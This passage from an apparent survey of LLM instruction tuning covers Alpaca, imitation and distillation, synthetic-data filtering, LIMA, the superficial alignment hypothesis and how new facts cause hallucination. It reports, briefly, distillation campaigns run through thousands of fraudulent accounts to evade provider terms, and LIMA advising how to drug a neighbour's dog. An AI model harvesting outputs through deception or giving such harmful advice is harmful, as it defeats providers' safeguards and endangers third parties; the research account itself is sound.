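With 179 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval for Alpaca's true win rate runs from about 43 to 58 percent. This rules out a large difference in how much these judges liked the answers, but not a modest one in either direction. The judges were five people from one laboratory, whose preferences may differ from those of other users. The researchers who wrote the test instructions also wrote the seeds, so the test requests resembled those Alpaca had trained on. The comparison shows that a small model can be trained cheaply to answer ordinary one-off requests in a way that people like. The requests did not systematically test knowledge, so the comparison gives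 little information about how Alpaca's knowledge compares with its teacher's.

Taori and colleagues reported several such weaknesses. Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because its teacher's answers were short. It could also produce toxic text and well-written misinformation. The team ruled out commercial use partly because they had not designed adequate safety measures. They later closed the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

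### The case against imitation

Several other groups soon trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's own. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued that the evaluations behind such results were misleading. They fine-tuned models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their broad dataset contained about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online and about 37,000 other ChatGPT answers. Their targeted dataset contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark.

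Crowdworkers compared the broad models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More training data barely changed these ratings. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the broad models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. The scores on Natural Questions show the difference between the two datasets:

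| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so targeted training closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger base model and ChatGPT. Some of the gains and losses may come from answer format. The benchmark counts exact matches, so a conversational answer can lose points even when it contains the right fact, and practice at giving short answers can raise the score. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training data was a poor match for the benchmarks. Format is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress on multiple-choice exam questions, where the model only has to pick an option.

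The imitation models copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13 percent of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81 percent, and ChatGPT itself, in a second answer, 83 percent. GPT-4 judged 98 percent of the imitation model's answers to have an authoritative tone, the same share as for ChatGPT. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method with a tidy overview, list and summary, but the explanation was entirely wrong. A crowdworker without the relevant expertise could easily prefer such an answer.

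Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, from which ChatGPT had learned far more than LLaMA. The imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of a pretraining dataset, and using a larger base model improved scores much more than adding conversations did. They also warn that training a model to state facts it did not learn in pretraining may teach it to guess. They still consider imitation useful when the base model is already strong, because it saves the cost of writing demonstrations. Imitation can also make a model somewhat more cautious, because their models produced less toxic text as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does.

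### What later distillation shows

The critique's title overstates its evidence. The targeted dataset improved factual accuracy, and the team acknowledged that its data collection methods were simple. The results support the narrower claim that fine-tuning on a modest amount of broad conversation data will not turn a weak base model into a strong one.

Recent results on narrow tasks fit that reading. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a student with 0.6 billion parameters that learned to summarise articles from one of two teachers of equal size. The student scored 18.7 points above its untuned version on summary quality when its teacher reasoned before answering, but gained a statistically insignificant 0.6 points when its teacher did not. So a very small model can learn more than tone from a teacher that is good at the task, but a poor choice of teacher can make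 the training almost useless.

The strongest teacher model is not always the best choice. *DOPD* (2026) reviews studies in which small student models had trouble learning from the answers of much stronger teachers.

Companies have also collected far more model-generated data than Gudibande and colleagues tried. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own, about 300 times the size of Alpaca's dataset. Anthropic holds that distillation can transfer powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. It has a commercial interest in that claim, and the number of exchanges is evidence of demand, not of how much the student models learned. Still, companies would have little reason to collect this much data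 if imitation copied only style.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that a student model can match its teacher's benchmark score and still fail on different inputs or be less willing to admit uncertainty. A student can also pick up behaviour that nobody meant to teach. For *Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained students only on correct answers to science and mathematics questions. Some teachers tended to accept harmful requests and others to avoid them. The training data contained neither harmful requests nor refusals, but the study concluded that this kind of distillation can still shift a student's behaviour.

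### Filtering synthetic answers

The Self-Instruct rules covered only wording and format, so many wrong answers got through. Developers now usually check content too, and the best available method depends on the task.

If a question has a known answer, a program can compare it with the answer in the demonstration and discard the demonstration when they differ. *Imprinting* did this with multiple-choice questions. For code, a developer can run the proposed solution against tests. A model often writes these tests too, so their quality limits the quality of the data. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that overly strict testing discards valuable solutions, and that poor ones dominate without any testing. It also cites an earlier comparison in which filtering with model-written tests brought no improvement.

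Most open-ended answers have no answer key or test, so developers use another model to judge them. Because this is slower than applying simple rules, the pipeline in *LegalOne* (2026), a project on legal models, first uses rules to remove obviously defective examples. A model then scores the rest from 1 to 10 on qualities such as whether the reasoning is sound and whether the answer follows from it. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) saves further computation by rejecting weak problems and solutions before the model has finished writing them.

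*Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) describes a Japanese financial dataset for which a judge scored each example on five qualities, and the developers kept only those with full marks on all five. Nearly every example got full marks for safety, but only 81.7 percent did for accuracy. Accuracy is also the quality a judge is least able to assess from the text alone, since the judge may be missing the same facts as the model that wrote the answer.

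Giving the judge a source helps with this. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a model writes questions and answers about German statutes, and a reviewing model checks each answer against the text of the statute, rejecting any that the text does not fully support or that bring in outside law. About 75 percent of the candidates passed (23,905 of 31,777). Such a reviewer can detect an invented notice period, for example, but not that a later statute has changed the period. Because it only removes examples, it also cannot add types of questions that the first model never wrote.

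Even strict judges miss errors. *DKL* (2026) filtered question-answer pairs about two books, keeping only those that a judge scored 10 out of 10. This removed 26 percent of the pairs for one book and 32 percent for the other, but it caught only about 71 percent of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. The pairs were test questions, but a filter for training data faces the same problem.

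Some developers check the judge against a second model instead of against people. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a study on training AI agents, compared GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol as judges of the same 100 records of agents at work. The two models agreed on 91 percent of keep-or-reject decisions. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but agreement does not measure accuracy, because both models can make the same wrong decision.

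### Limits in providers' terms

A model provider's terms may restrict the use of its models' output as training data. OpenAI's *Business Terms* give customers ownership of their output but forbid using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. The terms make exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute or sell them. A law firm could thus train a private tool to sort its documents, but training a rival general assistant would break the terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain a similar ban. Taori and colleagues named OpenAI's terms as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic use.

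Copyright may offer providers less protection. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if AI outputs are not copyrightable. Without copyright, a provider would have to rely mainly on its contract, which ordinarily binds only those who accepted it. The legal position is less clear for developers who train on answers that other people have posted online, as Gudibande and colleagues did.

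Anthropic said that the 16 million exchanges violated its terms and came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Providers also use technical defences, and Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods have since cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent.

Developers can also get answers from open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves under the models' own licences. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed studies from 2023 to 2025 and found a continued shift from paid services to these models. Another option is to use human-written text that already exists. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took web documents as the answers and had a lightly tuned LLaMA model write an instruction to fit each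 one. The same model then selected the best pairs for further training. After two rounds, the resulting model ranked first on the Alpaca leaderboard among LLaMA-based models not trained on a stronger model's answers.

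## How few examples instruction tuning needs, and what it teaches

Existing web text also supplied most of the answers for LIMA, an assistant that learned from only 1,000 demonstrations, about a fiftieth of Alpaca's number. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, wanted to find out how much of an assistant's quality comes from pretraining and how much from the training that follows. They drew on these sources:

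| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

The team looked for varied prompts but wanted all the answers to be in the style of a helpful assistant. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they kept a top answer only if it scored at least 10 and was 1,200 to 4,096 characters long. They also dropped answers that used the first person or referred to other answers. They chose the Reddit stories by hand, because popular posts there are often jokes. When they wrote answers themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it. How-to articles from wikiHow made up a fifth of the examples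 but about half of the answer text, because they are long.

The team trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. During training, the model got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers, which is normally a sign of memorisation, but the answers it wrote improved. The team therefore chose the final version by hand from those between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

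Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts, 230 written by team members and 70 taken from Reddit. LIMA's answer was as good or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's training data. These figures include ties, so the crowdworkers preferred GPT-4 in 57 percent of comparisons. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and failed 6.

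### Varying LIMA's data

To find out which properties of the data mattered, the team trained models with 7 billion parameters on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples led to higher grades than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Removing the quality and style filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as much filtered Stack Exchange data barely changed the grade.

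Zhou and colleagues conclude that variety and quality matter more than quantity. The evidence for variety is rough, because the two websites differ in more than the range of their questions. The quantity experiment added more examples from a single source, so it didn't test whether adding new kinds of example would have helped.

LIMA's original 1,000 demonstrations included no conversations, only single questions and answers, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. The team wrote 10 dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Since 30 dialogues are unlikely to have taught the model how conversations work, it more plausibly learned this from its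 pretraining text, and the dialogues made it use that ability.

Safety was harder to teach. LIMA's training data included 13 harmful or malicious requests, with answers that declined all or part of the request and explained why. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a drug and explained how to give it. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a different base model, Llama-2 7B, on LIMA's data raised the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer from 66 to 84 percent. One likely reason is that nearly all of LIMA's training examples answer the question.

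### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They use "alignment" to mean instruction tuning and RL from human feedback. A subdistribution of formats is one part of the range of text that a base model can produce, which includes forum arguments, exam papers and advertisements. Alignment makes the model write like an assistant.

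If the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough, and for LIMA it largely was. That does not prove the hypothesis, because a model might also learn something new from a few good examples. Later researchers have supported the hypothesis in two other ways, by changing very few of a model's weights and by changing none.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued for leaving all of a model's weights unchanged. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in its answers, they gave its base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Many of the tokens it ranked lower concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".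 The two models differed most at the start of an answer.

These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. The base model always continued from the chat model's words, which had already set the approach. Many tokens in fluent text are also easy to predict. And a single different token can determine the rest of the answer. A reply that begins with "Sorry" will differ almost entirely from one that begins with "Sure", but this method might count only the opening word as changed.

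Lin and colleagues then turned base models into assistants with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of text before the user's request, consisting of a general description of a good assistant and three fixed examples. The example answers are in the usual chat assistant style, with a friendly opening, numbered points where they suit the question, and a short summary. In one example, the user wants to torture a friend for stealing money, and the answer offers sympathy and better ideas.

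GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while Mistral's own SFT model averaged 4.44. Llama-2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 in its chat version, which was trained with both SFT and RL. The smaller Llama-2 7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. It scored only 3.18 when the examples in the prompt had plain answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from the style of the example answers.

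URIAL's success did not extend well to other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared URIAL with official instruction-tuned models on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each request has a follow-up. On first requests, URIAL matched the tuned version only for Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On follow-ups it did significantly worse, perhaps because its prompt contains no conversations. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require tuning.

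The argument from few changed weights starts with the small size of LoRA add-ons. Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, freezing everything in the Llama-2 base models except the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. They then trained that layer to imitate Llama-2-chat. Changing this layer can alter which words the model is likely to produce, but not how the earlier layers process the question. Chen and colleagues call whatever the model learns this way superficial knowledge.

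Neither the modified models nor the chat models gave harmful answers to a set of harmful questions. The modified models achieved on average 78 percent of the chat models' improvement in truthfulness, but only 58 percent of their improvement on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry. The base model just adds the three prices per dozen. The modified model starts with "To find the total cost", as the chat model does, and correctly works out the three subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but then adds them up to $894 instead of $694. Imitating the chat model's style got it as far as the correct subtotals because that style includes working in steps.

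How small the change looks also depends on the measure. Chopra compared a 1-billion-parameter model's overall internal activity before and after SFT and found a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means no change in direction. But when an interpretability tool separated that activity into finer features, their similarity fell as low as 0.557.

### What LIMA's test did not measure

LIMA's crowdworkers chose the answer they preferred from each pair. They did not check facts systematically or solve the problems themselves, and they saw only one answer per model for each prompt, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy or reliability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response.

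A judge can strongly prefer the less accurate of two models. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA version got 14.7 percent right and the mathematics version 46.5 percent. GPT-4o, given LIMA's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24 percent. It seems to have rewarded the chatty style. GPT-4o did better on questions that require combining several facts, where it preferred the more accurate model 57 percent of the time and the LIMA version 20 percent.

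Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned several base models on growing sets of up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions with several steps. Scores fitted a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. A score cannot exceed 100 percent, so the curve must flatten eventually, but it had not done so at the point where LIMA would suggest stopping.

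The team then had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. Format errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data. This supports the hypothesis for style but counts against the claim that later training teaches only style. It doesn't prove the models acquired a new ability, since they may have become more reliable at using one they already had.

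### Reasoning from 800 examples

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, argue that a few examples can be enough even for difficult reasoning. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and used two models to remove the easier ones, leaving 2,125 that a strong reasoning model had solved only one to three times in 32 attempts. Three reasoning models wrote solutions with full reasoning traces. The researchers scored these with a simple formula that favoured long traces and frequent use of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore", and kept the 800 highest-scoring solutions as the training set. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, dates this version to July 2025; the first had 817 examples.

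Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 800 examples raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 16.5 to 63.3 percent. Training the same model on 100,000 examples from an ordinary mathematics dataset lowered its score to 6.5 percent. The model scored 57.5 percent with 400 of the selected examples and 69.6 percent with 2,000. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the smaller differences may be noise.

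The starting model made a large difference. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture but saw less high-quality mathematics and code in pretraining, reached only 9.2 percent after the same training. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached 2.5 percent. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the examples draw out knowledge from pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because both 32-billion-parameter models had already been through other post-training.

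*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains a comparable result from a small set of reasoning traces in a similar way, saying the traces teach the model to format an ability it already has. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) adds that fine-tuning fails to teach missing reasoning skills unless it lasts about as long as pretraining, which effectively makes it more pretraining.

However, pretraining has changed since LIMA. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42 percent of the problems on a mathematics test. When they made it start every answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 78 percent, slightly more than a version trained with RL. This was partly because mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, included model-written reasoning traces,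 83 percent of which began with "Okay". The team then repeated the training on a smaller version of the data, once unedited and once with "chicken" in place of every "okay". When answers had to start with "Chicken", the model trained on the edited data solved 37.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.4 percent for the one trained on the unedited data.

A modern base model may already have seen many examples of the kind that SFT uses. It then needs only a few more to reason well, partly because its developers added such examples to pretraining. The claim that abilities come from pretraining becomes easier to support as pretraining includes more of the training that used to follow it.

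### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the disagreement to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to make it do a task well. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

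$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

If the program can use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting their length, the result is the conditional complexity, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$.

A program written from scratch to translate English into French would have to contain a large vocabulary, the grammar of both languages and thousands of idioms, but one with access to a pretrained model needs little more than a few sample translations to indicate the task. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 3,992 bits (499 bytes) raised the BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks that are complex on their own become simple once a pretrained model is available.

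The programs are short partly because the model itself compresses the examples. A text to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The answer "Four months" from the eviction example had a probability of 0.1, including its end marker, so it would take about 3.3 bits, which is its SFT loss of 2.303 converted from nats to bits. The higher the probability the model already gives an answer, the less information that answer adds.

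This definition settles some of the disputes. It puts training on few examples, training few weights and prompting on one scale, program length. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, small training sets in the middle, and LoRA add-ons among the longest. The definition also explains how LIMA can be right about small datasets while Raghavendra and colleagues are right that more data helps, since the amount of information a task needs depends on the score someone wants. With a 4,358-bit program, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 72.2 percent of GSM8K problems. Reaching 78.4 percent required a 151-kilobyte program, and much larger programs brought no substantial further gain.

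The results also weaken the conclusion that Chen and colleagues draw from the output layer. Training only that layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did, so a gain that training the output layer alone cannot reproduce may still require little information.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be to count as superficial. Their program lengths are upper limits, because no method can guarantee finding the shortest program. They also leave out the work of producing the program. On this measure, LIMO's 800 examples would count, but the tens of millions of problems that Ye and colleagues searched to find them would not.

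A short program can also contain facts as well as a format. A prompt stating that landlords who want to sell must now give four months' notice takes very few bytes, but it gives an older model a new legal fact. The measurements are good evidence that adapting a model can take little information, but they don't show that this information concerns only style.

### Why developers still use millions of examples

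A thousand demonstrations can teach a style because they all share it. LIMA's examples ranged from cooking to physics, so they had few facts in common, but nearly all of them answered the question directly, in an orderly way, and then stopped. Each training step therefore pushed the model towards the same habits, which it had already seen in pretraining. The varied prompts kept the model from linking those habits to a particular subject.

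Accuracy on difficult tasks improves more slowly, because practice with one kind of problem only partly helps with another. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an AI agent solved 6.2 percent of software problems with no demonstrations and 57.8 percent with 60,000, and the gains began to level off only after 48,000. The agent also took fewer steps, about 94 per problem instead of 115. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) increased its mathematics and code data from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million. Adding new problems improved performance, as did adding more solutions to the same problems.

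*NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that its models were still improving at 500,000 examples on a range of science and reasoning tests, which contradicts the idea that reasoning data stops helping after about 1,000. The models were smaller than LIMO's main model, but size does not explain the difference, because a 70-billion-parameter model also improved beyond 1,000 examples. The tests may explain part of it, since they required broad knowledge as well as reasoning. However, *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that larger datasets helped overall but could not overcome a ceiling on the hardest mathematics problems.

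General assistants also have to do much more than LIMA did, including writing code, using tools, holding long conversations and handling dangerous requests. LIMA's results show that leaving out even one of these abilities can seriously weaken a model. A developer who wanted 200 such abilities and needed 5,000 examples for each would need a million examples. Assistants must also be more reliable than LIMA, which failed 12 percent of the prompts that its creators graded. That rate is acceptable in an experiment but not in a product with millions of users. Model-written data is also cheap enough that even small improvements can be worth the cost.

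Data still needs to be chosen well when there is more of it. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that doubling a large reasoning dataset of mixed quality barely changed the average score and lowered mathematics accuracy by 4.92 percent. Adding only 0.4 percent more data instead, all of it high-quality, raised the average score, and some of the largest gains were in mathematics.

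## Domain adaptation: getting a field's facts into the model

A model can learn a style from a few demonstrations, but learning one fact rarely helps it learn another. A demonstration about the notice a landlord must give before selling teaches it nothing about the limit on a tenant's deposit, so teaching a model ten thousand facts about housing law requires training text that covers all of them.

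A field also has its own vocabulary, document formats and ways of reasoning. Continued pretraining on plain documents works well for vocabulary, because statutes and judgments use terms such as "possession" thousands of times in context and nobody has to write prompts. Demonstrations are more useful for formats and reasoning. A model trained on eviction notices can learn what a notice looks like, but not that it should draft one when a landlord describes his situation, or which details it should ask for first. Finished documents also tend to omit some of the steps behind them, which a demonstration can include as a reasoning trace.

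A field's facts are difficult to train into a model. According to the review of earlier work in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), continued pretraining works poorly for facts that are rare or very recent. With SFT on questions and answers, a higher score may come from the model learning the answer format rather than the facts.

Even with plenty of documents, a model picks up a field's style before its facts. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models on German medical documents and tested each at 18 points during training. A judge model compared their written answers with those of the original models, and multiple-choice exams measured their knowledge. The judge's preferences reached 90 percent of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens,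 while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the judge's separate ratings show a similar pattern: helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality improved until the end. A developer who stopped training once the answers sounded right would miss some of the medical knowledge the model could still have gained.

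Continued pretraining can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. To preserve this ability, Doll and colleagues merged each trained model with its original version by taking a kind of average of their weights.

### New facts and hallucination

Few developers have billions of tokens about a recent change in the law. A developer with a few thousand new facts might instead write them as questions and answers and fine-tune on those. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the facts a model already has. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?"

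The researchers first tested which questions the model could already answer. They put each question into ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones from each prompt. A fact counted as "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right, "maybe known" if the most likely answer was right with only some prompts, and "highly known" if the most likely answer was right with all ten. About 36 percent of the facts were unknown.

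The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, but with a dataset that was half unknown facts, test accuracy had fallen from 43.0 to 38.8 percent. The test questions were about facts not in the training data, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues therefore treat the fall as a rise in hallucination, meaning wrong answers about things the model had known.

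The damage was worse when every training example was unknown. Accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes. Across all the datasets, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and $u$ is the same share for unknown examples. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the data lowers the score by about 0.8 points, which is slightly more than learning the same number of known facts raises it. The pattern also held, with smaller effects, for kinds of question that were absent from the training data.

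Stopping training early prevents most of the harm, and so does removing examples that contain facts the model doesn't know. Neither helps a developer who wants to add facts, because both protect the old facts by giving up the new ones. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 kept their instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. That makes sense for a general assistant, but it doesn't add new knowledge, such as the contents of a new statute.

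A third remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7 percent of the test questions, but got 61.8 percent of those right, and that accuracy no longer fell with longer training. This works out to correct answers on about 36 percent of all questions, down from 43 percent, and wrong answers on about 22 percent, down from 57 percent. In law or medicine, the drop in wrong answers is probably worth the loss of some correct ones.

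SFT was more useful for facts that the model half knew. Training only on these "maybe known" facts gave a test accuracy of 43.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for training only on highly known ones. The gain came mostly because the model retrieved other half-known facts more reliably. This fits the view that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) found, in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, that medical fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's internal representations, which fits the same view.

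### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, but the result has held up on newer ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training data reached 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

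The 2024 study suggested that the model picks up a habit of answering without knowing, as Gudibande and colleagues had suspected of imitation data. Two other explanations are that the model runs out of capacity for facts, or that new facts interfere with similar old ones. To separate the three, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning the same number with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. A lack of capacity or a general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases, so the results favor interference.

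The explanation that remains is interference, and a simplified model of memory shows how it could work. Suppose the network represents each subject by a vector $k$ and each answer by a vector $u$, and scores an answer by how well it matches what is stored for that subject. One small training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

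$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor compares the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, by an amount that depends on how much the model's representation of Bergadena resembles that of Milan. After enough such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy".

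The researchers checked this prediction by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. After 10,000 new facts, the losses were 10.3 points for the most realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the two mixed kinds, and 2.1 for pure identifiers. This order matches how similar the names were to real cities inside the untrained model. The theory predicts only the order of the losses, not their size. The experiment also does not fully rule out the guessing explanation, since a model might learn to guess only when a name looks like random characters, which would also leave its answers about real places unaffected.

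*MixSD* (2026) instead attributes the damage to training answers written by people or other models, which force the model to imitate wording it finds improbable. That may matter for long answers, but it cannot explain the difference between Bergadena and the identifiers, since both sets of target answers were only country names. An earlier result in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) fits interference better. After a model learned new facts, the answers it had learned became much more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

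Interference is an awkward problem for domain adaptation because a field's new facts often resemble its old ones. "Ground 1A" differs from "Ground 1" by a single character, and many drug names are easy to confuse.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting of known facts with self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on known facts so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. In the main training they added a second term to the loss that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with plain SFT. The method also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's data, where accuracy on known facts ended 1.7 points below its peak instead of 7.4, and answer quality did not fall. Training only the attention layers, which move information between positions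 in the text, also protected known facts, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new ones.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a variant of fine-tuning in which the model trains on its own attempts after a teacher corrects them. When used to train models on recent news stories, it preserved their old abilities best of the methods compared, but accuracy on the news stayed below 11 percent in all three models. A model that knows nothing about an event writes mostly wrong attempts, which give the teacher little correct text to build on.

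### Why a fact needs many wordings

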